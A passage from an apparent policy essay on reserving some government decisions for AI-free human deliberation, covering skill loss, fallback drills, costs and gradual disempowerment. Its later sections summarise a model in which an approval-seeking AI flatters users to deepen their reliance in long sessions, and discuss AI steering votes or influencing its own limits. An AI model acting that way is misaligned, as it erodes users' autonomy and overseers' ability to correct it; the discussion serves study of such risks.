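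A parliament could collect better evidence itself. Each year it could choose a few clerks at random to summarise an unfamiliar report without AI. Outside experts could then mark these summaries mixed in with some from earlier years, without being told which year each came from. The parliament should start before most of its clerks are used to AI tools, or it will have no baseline for later results.

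### People who never learned

New clerks who rely on AI from the start may never learn to do the work without it. The same worry is behind recent school bans, which try to protect learning. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban applies to elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium applies to all students. It is too early to know whether students learn more as a result, and neither district can control what students use at home.

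An experiment at a Turkish high school gives some support to the worry, but less to a complete ban. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let nearly 1,000 students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only books and notes, but did 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Students given hints did better still in practice, and about as well as the book group in the exam.

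A parliament could let trainee clerks use AI that asks questions or points to the relevant rule, as long as it doesn't write the answer. That may work in mathematics, which has correct answers, but an AI tutor that hints at what matters in a report on benefits steers the trainee's judgment. Clerks would do better to learn from an experienced colleague for at least some of their training.

### The 72-hour test

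Many institutions say that people would take over if AI failed, but few have tried it. A writer on AI safety, with chemical plants in mind, has proposed testing whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, starting this week. Passing requires a fallback that staff have rehearsed and managers have watched them carry out, not just a line in a risk register promising a switch to manual work.

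The proposal starts by defining triggers, so that nobody has to argue about the rules during a crisis. Any one trigger is enough to turn the AI off or limit it to giving advice. In a plant, the triggers would be signs that the AI is failing, such as corrupted data or erratic recommendations; a pressure or temperature close to the safety limit; and an operator's sense that the AI's advice doesn't match what she sees.

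The operator at the controls may declare the emergency without waiting for the team that runs the AI. Her supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. Security staff investigate, but they can't veto an urgent safety decision. Each plant also sets a time limit, such as 30 minutes to bring a unit to a stable state, and uses drills to check whether people meet it. After the emergency, the AI returns only as an adviser at first, while people keep running the unit and compare the AI's recommendations with their own decisions.

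No plant has published results from such a test, and the proposal's worked example, in which recovery takes longer than everyone expected, is hypothetical. A ministry also has no real equivalent of the separate safety systems that shut down a plant when pressure gets too high, so a bad briefing does not set off an alarm.

Triggers are therefore harder to write for an office. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which participants struggled to say when a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks stops being a routine problem and becomes a national crisis. They also had to deal with an AI developer that their own government had publicly backed, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. A ministry that has spent millions on an assistant would be in a similar position, so the official who bought the assistant should not decide whether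 to switch it off.

A ministry could choose countable triggers for turning the assistant off. It might do so if a weekly check of 20 summaries finds two serious omissions, if the assistant misquotes the law in a document that has reached the minister, or if security staff suspect tampering. Any senior official could also call for a one-day pause without having to prove their doubts. Scopelliti's *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?* calls the wider aim "human command continuity", meaning that it stays clear who is in charge when an automated response is itself part of the problem.

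Three days is also rather short. FEMA plans for 30, and the London laboratory needed months. An office can get through almost any 72 hours by postponing difficult work, so the test is useful only if it includes a decision that can't wait. For a parliament, which can usually postpone a vote, a better test would be to take one bill through every stage without AI each year.

### A two-day drill for a ministry

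The following drill adapts FEMA's exercises and the 72-hour test for the ministry that oversees the benefits agency. No ministry is known to have run it.

In the scenario, a software fault may have wrongly stopped payments to 4,000 people. By 4 pm on the second day, the ministry must decide whether to restart every payment at once or check the claims first. Restarting them all would send money to some people who are no longer entitled to it, but checking first would leave others without money for food or rent. The planners base the scenario on a case the ministry handled before it used AI, with the names and figures changed, so they know which facts mattered and how long officials took.

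Forty people take part while the rest of the ministry works normally, so no real claimant has to wait. For the participants, technicians switch off chatbots, drafting and summarising tools, AI answers in search, machine translation and the software that ranks email. Spreadsheets, telephones and a copy of the payment database stay on. Technicians also switch off email for the first two hours to test the printed contact list.

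| Time | Task | Target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | The duty officer learns that the assistant has misquoted benefit rules in three briefings | She declares the fallback within 30 minutes | She waits for the supplier's approval |
| 9:30 | Technicians switch off the tools, then try to reach a chatbot from each computer | One hour | Any AI tool still works |
| 9:30 | Managers phone the participants from the printed list | 36 of 40 reached in an hour | Nobody can reach a person the decision depends on |
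| 11:30 | The minister is out of reach and her deputy takes over | He finds his written powers within 15 minutes | Two people think they are in charge |
| 12:00 | Four analysts each read a 90-page file and write a two-page briefing, without conferring | By 17:00 | A briefing leaves out more than two of the ten facts the planners chose |
| Day 2, 9:00 | The deputy and seven officials write down first judgments, then discuss the options | Three hours | Nobody considers any option beyond the two in the file |
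| 12:00 | One lawyer drafts the order and another checks it against the printed law | Three hours | An error changes who gets paid |
| 15:00 | The deputy decides, signs and writes a page of reasons | By 16:00 | There is no decision, or it exceeds his powers |
| 16:00 | A regional office hears the order by phone and explains what it will do | One hour | It would pay the wrong people |

Some of these targets are guesses, and the first drill will show which to change. The reading time is realistic, since 90 pages at two minutes a page take three hours and leave two hours for writing, but an analyst who has forgotten how to skim will run out of time.

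The drill distinguishes slowness from error. If a briefing has all ten facts but arrives at 6 pm, that suggests a shortage of people or practice, which the ministry can plan around. A briefing that arrives at 3 pm but omits the fact that half of the 4,000 have children is more dangerous, because nobody at the next day's meeting would know that anything was missing. The planners should also check whether the four analysts left out the same facts. If they did, the file or their training may be at fault.

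The ministry should choose the analysts by lot. If 30% of its analysts can no longer do the task, a random group of four will include at least one of them 76% of the time. Volunteers are likely to be the people who still enjoy working this way, so they would make the ministry look better prepared than it is. Staff should know that a drill will take place that season, but not on which days, or some of them will ask the assistant for notes the night before.

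The planners should record secret AI use without penalty, as the committee does with accidents, because these reports can show what the printed records lack. For example, if three people ask a chatbot for the same legal definition, the printed records are missing a page with that definition.

After each exercise, FEMA requires a written report that the official responsible for the function must approve. The ministry could also set a deadline, perhaps three months later, for repeating every task that failed, because the report may otherwise go unused.

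How often to hold the drill depends partly on how quickly staff leave. If a fifth of them are replaced each year, the share who have never taken part reaches 20% one year after a drill and about 36% after two. An annual drill is therefore the better choice for a function that people's incomes depend on, though it takes twice as much staff time as a drill every two years.

Even then, two days a year can reveal that a skill has been lost but will do little to maintain it. Pilots maintain their skills partly by flying by hand on ordinary flights. An analyst could likewise write one real briefing a month without AI, on a subject with no urgent deadline, then discuss it with a colleague who has read the same documents.

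## What an AI-free channel costs

A council that kept AI out of ten important decisions a year, and rehearsed working without it, would spend roughly $100,000 a year on staff time and equipment. That figure doesn't include delays, decisions that turn out worse without AI analysis, or the exclusion of people who need machine translation or writing help to take part. The harm from worse decisions could easily outweigh everything else combined.

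### Staff time

Keeping a channel free of AI takes extra staff time, roughly as much as AI would have saved. British government departments have tried to measure that saving in trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes the largest trial, in which 20,000 employees used Copilot for the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to figures published by the UK Parliament, though 17% noticed no clear saving.

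Those are users' own estimates, and the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improves on this by comparing 1,716 staff who had Copilot with 2,535 who did not. Both groups said how long they spent on eight routine tasks. The estimated saving was 10 minutes a day, or 19 minutes once the analysts allowed for users' greater interest in and experience with AI. The estimate may have risen so much because people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway. Staff had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody measured their work beforehand.

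The 19-minute figure is also hard to interpret. It appears to be the average saving per task, because users saved 26 minutes on searching, 25 on email and 24 on summarising. Eight savings of 19 minutes would add up to about two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour.

*Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade, with 1,000 licences over three months. Copilot saved 1.3 hours per drafting task, 0.8 hours per research summary and 0.7 hours per set of meeting notes, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. But the department found no evidence that these savings made staff more productive, and Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that scheduling and generating images took longer with the tool. So an hour saved may be worth less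 to an employer than an hour's pay.

The time saved per task gives a rough estimate of the extra hours a protected decision needs. If staff draft 15 documents, summarise 30 pieces of research and write up 10 meetings for the library closure, they would need about 50 more hours without AI. The tools in these trials are two years old, and current ones can do more of a job unaided, so the figure for 2026 is probably higher. The estimate can't be applied to casework, because the Department for Work and Pensions gave no licences to frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres.

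Councillors would also need more time. At two minutes a page, twelve of them would take 72 hours in total to read the 180-page finance report, compared with about an hour for the three-page briefing. If the council pays its members a fixed allowance, the extra hours don't appear in its accounts, but councillors have less time for residents.

### Delay, rooms and access

Delaying a decision can be expensive, though some delays cost nothing. If a council would save $300,000 a year by closing a library, and working without AI delays the vote by three weeks, it forgoes about $17,000 in savings. The net loss is smaller because residents keep the library for those three weeks. The council can often avoid the delay by starting earlier, since it knows its budget deadline months ahead.

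The council has no secrets to protect, so it can meet in its usual chamber and avoid most of the cost of facilities. US contractors who handle classified work need secure rooms with intrusion detection and shielding against radio signals, and only US citizens may build them. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the price at around $500 a square foot for large rooms and often over $1,000 for small ones. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. At $1,000 a square foot, a 600-square-foot room would cost $600,000, about as much as running the whole channel for six years.

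Translation is cheap enough that the council has little excuse for excluding people. If 20 of the 400 letters about the library are in other languages and each takes a human translator an hour, translating them would cost about $1,300 at average local government pay and benefits. Spoken interpretation costs more, but the available figures don't list it separately. Involve's *How to guides* include a sample budget for a local citizens' assembly, which allows a combined £7,500 to £15,000 for the venue, catering and accessibility, which includes sign language, braille and interpretation.

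Residents who need a chatbot to write a letter can still use one, because the ban on AI applies only once the letter arrives. The council would have to make exceptions for some of its own staff, as in the rules for the protected meeting. Neurodivergent users were among those who found Copilot most helpful in the trial at the Department for Work and Pensions.

### Decisions made without AI analysis

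No one has measured how much worse a council's decisions would be without AI. Forecasting contests give the best current comparison of human and AI judgment, because everyone can see afterwards who was right.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In spring 2026, both teams answered 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the AI systems could not see the professionals' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team's score had reached −0.26 by the summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system that summer, down from nine in the spring.

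The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another test to compare AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *The copier line* criticises the part of that benchmark in which forecasters see a market's current estimate before giving their own. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the estimate they had seen, and none demonstrably did better. Matching the experts on those questions may therefore require little more than copying the market. Even so, AI forecasting is clearly improving. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says it is now close, though he works with an AI forecasting company and so has a stake in the question.

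The questions in these contests resemble the parts of a council decision that can be checked soon afterward, such as how much a closure will save next year or whether a state grant will arrive by March. A council without AI would probably lose more on these questions than the contests suggest, because its finance officer is not a professional forecaster. The contests are much less relevant to whether a quiet branch library is worth keeping for the people who rely on it, because nobody can look up the right answer to that later.

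Even slightly worse decisions could be expensive. Suppose the better of two options is worth $500,000 more to the town, and AI analysis would raise the council's chance of choosing it from 70% to 75%. Going without AI costs an average of $25,000 per decision. If the improvement is only two percentage points, the cost is $10,000. These percentages are invented, and a biased tool could lower the chance of a good choice instead. AI has also improved some group discussions in experiments, and the council would give up that benefit too.

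The council can limit this loss by adopting the loose rule for discussion, which would let a clerk ask an AI system to forecast the savings from a closure. The channel would no longer be strictly AI-free, but members would still decide for themselves what the savings were worth.

### A yearly budget

The starting budget below assumes that each protected decision takes 60 extra staff hours and that an hour costs $70. A good official figure exists only for the hourly cost. State and local governments in the United States paid an average of $66.45 per hour worked, including benefits, in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026).

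| Item | Assumption | At $70 an hour | At $66.45 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected decisions | 10 a year, 60 extra staff hours each | $42,000 | $39,870 |
| Drills | 2 a year, 40 people for 8 hours each | $44,800 | $42,528 |
| Equipment | A guess, covering computers, printing and checks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | | **$106,800** | **$102,398** |
| Per protected decision | | $10,680 | $10,240 |

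The drills cost slightly more than the extra work on all ten decisions, even though the budget includes only the participants' time and not the work of writing the scenario and running the drills. In an undated price list in the files of the City of Santa Ana, California, a drill costs $30,000 to $75,000 and a full-scale exercise involving several agencies costs $150,000. Those prices cover planning, facilitation and a written report, but presumably not the wages of the city's own staff.

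Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters. The low hourly cost is the average for office support staff, and the high one is the average for managers and professionals. Both are March 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State and local government workers by occupational and industry group*.

| Assumption | Low case | High case | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the drills | The council's own staff, in time they already have | A contractor, at $75,000 a drill | $102,000 to $252,000 |
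| Extra hours per decision | 30 | 130, which includes councillors' reading | $82,000 to $149,000 |
| Hourly cost | $45.10 | $75.88 | $76,000 to $114,000 |
| Equipment | $10,000 | $40,000 | $92,000 to $122,000 |

Hiring a contractor affects the cost most, and the council can avoid hiring one by basing a drill on one of its own old cases. It could also replace one drill a year with a seminar, which costs $5,000 to $25,000 according to a similar list in the City of Santa Ana's files. If the council runs the drills itself, the cost depends mostly on the number of extra hours per decision. It could measure those hours cheaply by keeping timesheets for its first two or three protected decisions.

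Hourly costs also vary by place and seniority. Marin County's *Updated Cost Estimate for Manual Recount 06/20/26* (2026) lists rates for a June 2026 recount from $58 an hour for a technician to $160 for the registrar. A decision that needs a lot of the city attorney's time will cost more than an estimate based on the average.

Local governments already pay far more than $10,000 to have people think carefully about a single question. According to New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025), a citizens' assembly in Petaluma, California, spent five weekends on a land-use dispute and cost $450,000, and one on whether Victoria and Saanich in Canada should merge had a budget of 750,000 Canadian dollars. In Britain, Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the range at £150,000 to £750,000, and its *How much does a citizens' jury cost?* gives £60,000 to £200,000 for a citizens'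 jury, which is smaller. Much of the extra cost arises because an assembly has to recruit, pay and feed its members, whereas a council already has them.

An assembly's budget can also understate its real cost. Fort Collins, Colorado, paid $150,000 for its assembly, but private money, help from nonprofits and volunteered staff time brought the full value closer to $500,000. The budget for an AI-free channel would similarly leave out the evenings councillors spend reading.

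### What the other options would cost

The budget above is for reserving certain decisions. The other options differ enormously in price. For a council with 500 office staff, rough costs at $66.45 an hour would be:

| Option | Assumptions | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI throughout the council | Each person loses 26 minutes on 220 days a year | $3.2 million a year |
| Reserve one stage, the meeting itself | 100 meetings, each with 0.7 hours more for minutes | $4,700 a year |
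| Run an AI-free channel in parallel on a sample | 750 AI-free panel decisions, by three people for an hour each | $150,000 for one comparison |
| Keep an AI-free channel for emergencies | The drills and equipment from the budget | $63,000 a year, plus the cost of a plan |

The cost estimate for a ban is the least certain. The actual cost would be lower if staff waste much of the time that AI saves them, and higher if current tools save more time than those of 2024. The estimate also leaves out the loss of AI analysis on every decision, including many routine ones that pass none of the tests for protection. A ban would need very large benefits to justify costing about thirty times as much as the reserved list.

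Reserving only the meeting is so cheap that any council could afford it, but it does nothing about what members read beforehand.

The cost estimate for the sampled channel is based on two sets of 250 cases, as in the earlier example of benefit claims. One AI-free panel decides each case in the first set, and two panels separately decide each case in the second, for a total of 750 panel decisions. A council could use housing applications as its cases, and would have to repeat the comparison when it changed its AI tools.

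Elections show why checking a sample is easier than doing everything by hand. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Republicans in Gillespie County, Texas, employed 350 people for more than 2,300 hours to hand-count their 2024 primary, and that wage costs were on track to be more than double those of the 2020 primary. An audit in Shasta County, California, needed 19 staff and 264 hours, according to Verified Voting's *Hand Counted Paper Ballots*. States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts* explains that an audit only has to check that the machines counted correctly, without tallying an official result. People counting by hand also make mistakes. In a trial in Mohave County, Arizona, seven experienced election workers spent three days on 850 ballots and made 46 errors, County News reports. A council that compares AI-free with AI-assisted decisions should likewise not assume that the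 AI-free ones are correct.

An emergency channel needs a written plan as well as drills. The City of Flagstaff's *Second Amendment Professional Services Contract* (2025) sets aside $92,119 for plans to keep the Arizona city's 15 divisions and its executive, legislative and judicial branches running during a disaster. College Station, Texas, agreed to pay up to $107,845 for its plan, according to *Continuity of Operations Plan Contract* (2023). Adding a chapter on working without AI to an existing plan should cost much less than either.

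### The channel as insurance

A council can compare the yearly cost of the channel with the loss it might prevent, much as it would for flood insurance. The channel pays for itself if the yearly chance of the loss is higher than:

break-even chance = yearly cost / (share of the loss the channel would save × size of the loss)

Suppose a long failure of the council's AI tools would cost the city $50 million, and the channel would save 20% of that, or $10 million. With the starting budget of $106,800, the channel would break even if the chance of such a failure were about 1.1% a year, or once in roughly 94 years. With the official hourly cost, the break-even chance is about 1.0%. These estimates ignore any loss from worse decisions. If that loss were $250,000 a year, as in the example of a five-point drop in the chance of choosing well, the break-even chance would rise to about 3.6%.

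The result depends heavily on the assumed $50 million loss, which may be too high for a small city. An undated document in the files of the City of Eugene, Oregon, estimates the value of six public services after a disaster, including police, fire and courts. It values police and fire services at eleven times their budgets because people need them most in an emergency. The six services together come to about $283,000 a day, so all of them would have to stop for nearly six months to cause a $50 million loss. Losing AI would not by itself stop them all, since a council would still have its fire engines. A 30-day failure at the full daily cost would cause a loss of $8.5 million, and the channel would pay for itself only if such failures happened at least once every 17 years or so. At today's prices, the loss would be larger and the channel easier to justify.

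A council worried only about outages could also drop the ten protected decisions and keep the drills and equipment. With a $50 million loss, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.6%, but only if staff who practise just twice a year could still prevent 20% of the loss.

The council can improve all these guesses for an outage by asking similar cities how often their systems have failed and for how long, estimating what a lost day costs, and running a drill to see how much work continues without AI.

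A council can't calculate what an AI-free channel is worth as a safeguard against gradual disempowerment. There are no past cases from which to estimate a yearly chance, and a slow loss of influence doesn't happen in any particular year. Nobody can put a defensible monetary value on people permanently losing control of their government. One council's channel would presumably prevent only a tiny share of that harm, and even less if rivals who use AI freely gain an advantage, but nobody knows how much.

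The formula's result depends heavily on what share of the loss the channel would prevent. Suppose the loss is worth $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the council's channel would prevent a millionth of it. The expected benefit is $100,000 a year, almost exactly what the channel costs. If the channel would prevent a ten-millionth instead, the benefit is only $10,000, and if it would prevent a hundred-thousandth, the benefit is $1 million. No evidence favours one of these shares over the others, so a council could get whatever answer it wanted by choosing the share.

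A council would do better to ask first whether the channel is worth about $100,000 a year for protecting against outages, giving staff practice and checking its AI tools. If so, any effect on gradual disempowerment comes at no extra cost. If not, the council would need a separate reason to believe that the channel slows disempowerment at all.

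## Whether the channel slows gradual disempowerment

No institution has run an AI-free channel long enough to show whether it slows gradual disempowerment. The closest thing to a test is a mathematical model of how people come to rely on an adviser they are always free to ignore.

### How reliance builds up

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI system that can only give advice. In its example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and nobody has forced the driver to do anything.

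In the model, reliance (e) is the share of a person's choices that follow the advice. In the rest, the person does what they would have done anyway. Each round of advice changes reliance as follows:

new reliance = (1 − d) × e + h × (1 − e)

Here h is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. h is multiplied by 1 − e, the share of choices the person still makes alone, because reliance can only spread to those choices. If h and d stay constant, reliance settles at h / (h + d), whatever its starting level.

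The AI system can influence h. It is rewarded for the user's approval, and users who already rely on it approve more readily because they question its answers less. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a flattering, slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Flattery gets it less approval now but more later, so whether flattery increases its total reward depends on how long the relationship will last.

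In Oberman's main example, a flattering message loses the AI system 0.1 points of approval. It also raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 points in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, flattery in the first round regains only 0.097 points over the other 14. With a sixteenth round it regains 0.102, slightly more than it lost. A system that maximises approval would therefore never build reliance in 15-round sessions, but would in 16-round ones. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same system with the same reward can be harmless in short sessions and not in long ones.

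Oberman calls his formula a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that traffic is ahead and picks a third route. Good committee members do this routinely, and for them his limits overstate the possible loss.

### Checks, caps and resets

A safety check at launch guarantees almost nothing. A single message can change people's behaviour only as far as they already rely on the AI system, so every message passes the check. But the messages also increase reliance, which the check measured only at launch. Oberman proves that if the relationship is long enough, no limit based only on reliance at launch can rule out an almost total loss of control. A parliament that tests an assistant for six months and then approves it for ten years has this problem.

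A cap on reliance does better, provided that the conversation can't change the cap. In the simplest case, where a person faces the same choice repeatedly, a 20% cap limits their loss to 20% of what they could otherwise have secured. The loss can be larger when one decision affects the next. With a horizon of about ten rounds, Oberman's bound for a 5% cap allows a loss of up to half of what the person could have achieved.

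Regular resets return reliance to zero. If they come often enough, they remove the AI system's incentive to build reliance, because it never has time to benefit. A cap usually leaves that incentive in place. However, resets don't limit the system's influence between one reset and the next.

Caps and resets don't undo past steering. Suppose a council follows its AI system's advice in only 5% of votes, but the system recommends selling the library building every time the question comes up. After 50 such votes, there is a 92% chance that the council has sold the building, and a cap can't reverse the sale. This is another argument for reserving decisions that are hard to reverse. Caps and resets also don't restore lost skill. Oberman assumes that people's unaided ability stays constant, but notes that it actually declines with disuse.

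An AI-free channel is an imperfect version of both safeguards. If a council's rules reserve a fifth of its decisions for humans alone, its overall reliance on AI can't exceed 80%, which is a loose cap. A week without AI is only a partial reset, since members return to the assistant with most of their trust intact. The council could also regularly delete whatever the assistant has stored about each member. That would be somewhat less convenient, but it would make it harder for the assistant to learn what each member likes to hear.

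Regular practice without AI could also make reliance fade faster. The numbers below are invented to show how much this might matter and are not Oberman's.

| How strongly advice builds reliance (h) | Long-run reliance if d = 0.01 | Long-run reliance if d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 67% |

If h is 0.05 and AI-free practice raises d from 0.01 to 0.05, long-run reliance falls from 83% to 50%. With one round a week, reliance would drop from 83% to about 62% after ten weeks. If a better assistant then doubles h, long-run reliance rises to 67%, and practice would have to raise d to 0.10 to bring it back to 50%.

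Nobody has measured h or d in an institution. Practice may do much less than this, because some of AI's influence seems to fade slowly, as in the picture experiments by Vicente and Matute.

People who rely less on AI also lose some of the benefit when its advice is good. Oberman answers that reliance matters even when the advice is good. He describes an AI system that always recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. The results are as good as before, but the person could no longer resist if the system changed.

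### Evasion, rivals and stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, mostly as stopgaps. Such limits give up some of the value that AI could provide, so people have a reason to evade them. The limits also fail if rivals don't adopt them.

As AI improves, keeping a channel free of it will probably mean giving up more benefits and facing more pressure to shorten the list of reserved decisions. Some evasion would be secret, like the shadow AI already common in parliaments, but some would be legal. If AI-free lawmaking is slow, a government can put more policy into regulations that ministers issue without a full debate. Parliament would still follow its own rules, but they would cover fewer and fewer important decisions. Parliament could partly prevent this by reserving whole subjects, such as AI decisions on benefits,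 whatever legal form the rules on them take.

Rivals matter more the more the channel slows an organisation down. Suppose half of an economy belongs to companies whose boards make their biggest decisions without AI, and that this slows their growth from 4% a year to 3.9%. After 30 years, they still have 49% of the economy. If it slows their growth to 2%, their share falls to 36%. A company that reserves only a short list of decisions for humans could therefore survive competition that would ruin one that bans AI entirely. Armies are more exposed to competition than companies are, and councils are less exposed, because a town doesn't go out of business when its neighbour decides faster.

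Kulveit and colleagues also warn that protecting one system can shift the burden to another. For example, if people lose their wages and live instead on payments funded by taxes on AI companies, they depend much more on the state remaining accountable to them. An AI-free channel in parliament would then have to protect people's incomes as well as their say in the law, and those who wanted to weaken it would have more to gain.

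Oberman raises a related problem with his own cap. It works only if the AI system does not influence it, but the people who set an institution's cap also use the system. Members who rely on an assistant for most of their work will decide every few years whether the list of reserved decisions is too long, and some will ask the assistant for advice. Oberman's guarantee covers one person's relationship with one adviser, and he leaves open whether any cap could hold for a whole civilisation. A parliament can at least make its list hard to shorten, for instance by requiring a two-thirds majority.

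*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) makes the most direct case for something like an AI-free channel. Sahoo proposes requiring people to deliberate on high-impact decisions themselves, even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. On this view, keeping that ability justifies slower decisions. He would also give long-term institutions constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that the latest crisis can't use them up.

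In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Two more familiar safeguards, formal ways to contest AI decisions and minimum levels of attention for important problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These dates depend on his assumptions and are not a forecast. They also do not cover mandatory deliberation, so we can't tell from them whether it would work better.

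If an AI-free channel also only delays the loss, it could still be worth having. Ten more years would give researchers time to find a lasting solution. But the delay would be wasted if people mistook the channel for that solution and stopped looking.

### Letting AI do the competing

The objection about rivals assumes that people who deliberate without AI must also compete without it. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who need time to work out what they want. Pausing the competition while they think would mean halting economic development as well as any fighting. Instead, each could have AI systems earn money and provide protection on their behalf while they deliberate at their own pace. Alice and Bob would later tell their AI systems how to use the influence the systems had built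 up.

A country that followed this plan could let AI run its companies and defences while its parliament settled the largest questions without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the compatible point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The plan depends on AI that reliably serves the people it represents. If the systems pursue goals of their own, Alice will have nothing left to direct by the time she finishes deliberating.

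Christiano himself saw persuasion as a weak point, because people have to talk to each other to deliberate, and any conversation can be used to manipulate someone. *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was current, describes what might happen if AI persuasion became very effective. People would fear manipulation by other groups' AI systems and shut themselves and their children off from anything that contradicted their beliefs. Society could then split into closed groups that no longer cooperate. The paper's main reason for doubting this scenario was that short attempts at persuasion had shown little effect, but that reason is weaker now that AI has beaten champion debaters in short text conversations.

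An AI-free channel could turn into a closed group of this kind if its members all thought alike, so it should include people from opposing parties.

The researcher Wei Dai doubted that deliberation would go well without competition. He thought today's habits of reasoning spread partly because societies that adopted them won wars and grew rich, and that without that pressure people might drift into worse ones. He guessed that poor deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to failures that are harder to avoid. These guesses aren't based on data, but a committee that never has to compare its work with anyone else's could well become complacent, which is one more reason to check its decisions against those of an AI-assisted channel.

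Christiano also noted that Alice and Bob both have reason to promise to respect each other while neither knows who will end up more powerful. But if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one may be clearly ahead before they agree, and will no longer need to make that promise. A parliament has the same reason to settle the rules of its AI-free channel early, before anyone knows which party or company those rules will hold back.

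### An AI delegate for everyone

Another strategy would give every person an AI delegate to advise and act for them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for this in a short 2025 post, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. A good delegate would invest its user's money as skilfully as anyone else's money is invested. It would also warn the user when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a government. To ensure that delegates served their users, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outside firms customise their models, and these firms would compete to offer the most loyal version.

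A delegate has one clear advantage over an AI-free channel, which protects people only through the few who take part in it. It could help someone who will never sit on a committee, and do so as fast as AI systems make decisions.

One commenter on the post objected that delegates would come either too early or too late. As long as it takes skill to use AI well, a company's legal team will get more out of it than a tired worker. By the time skill no longer matters, the worker may have lost her job and have nothing left to bargain with. Someone would also have to pay for billions of delegates, and a government that ran the scheme could make them loyal to itself. Another commenter replied that powerful groups are not all on the same side, and some would defend the scheme if others tried to corrupt it.

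Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks personal AI delegates would help only slightly, because companies and states would have them too. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but can sometimes outwit them because they are human. A cheap delegate would have little chance against a model running on a thousand times as much computing power. A company's AI systems can also share information and follow one strategy, while millions of personal delegates would have to coordinate on behalf of owners who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state that works to empower its citizens.

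An AI-free channel could help to keep a state that way, so the two strategies could work together. A citizen might use her delegate to find out that a bill would cut her benefits and to arrange a meeting with her representative, then tell him about it in person. But she will seldom overrule a delegate good enough to protect her, and in Oberman's model her reliance on it could approach 100%. If her representative also left his voting decisions to a delegate, they could both end up repeating to each other what AI had told them.

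### Doubts about the threat

An AI-free channel may also protect against the wrong danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or a few people gaining power over everyone else. He considers gradual disempowerment a useful way to look at those risks, but not an important separate risk. He expects that if AI systems did what people wanted and told them the truth, leaders would notice they were losing control and correct course.

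If Davidson is right, the channel would still be useful, but for a different purpose. Against misaligned AI, it would let officials decide whether to shut down a system without taking advice from that system. Against a small group seizing power, who takes part matters much more than whether they use AI, since a president and six loyal advisers could plan a coup without it.

Kulveit disagrees with Davidson and expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who would be left approving their proposals. He notes that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the government uses it. A critic replied that British kings' loss of power was not too gradual to notice, since Charles I was executed after a civil war and James II was deposed. On that reading, formal power is harder to take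 away than Kulveit suggests, and the people who hold it usually notice and fight back.

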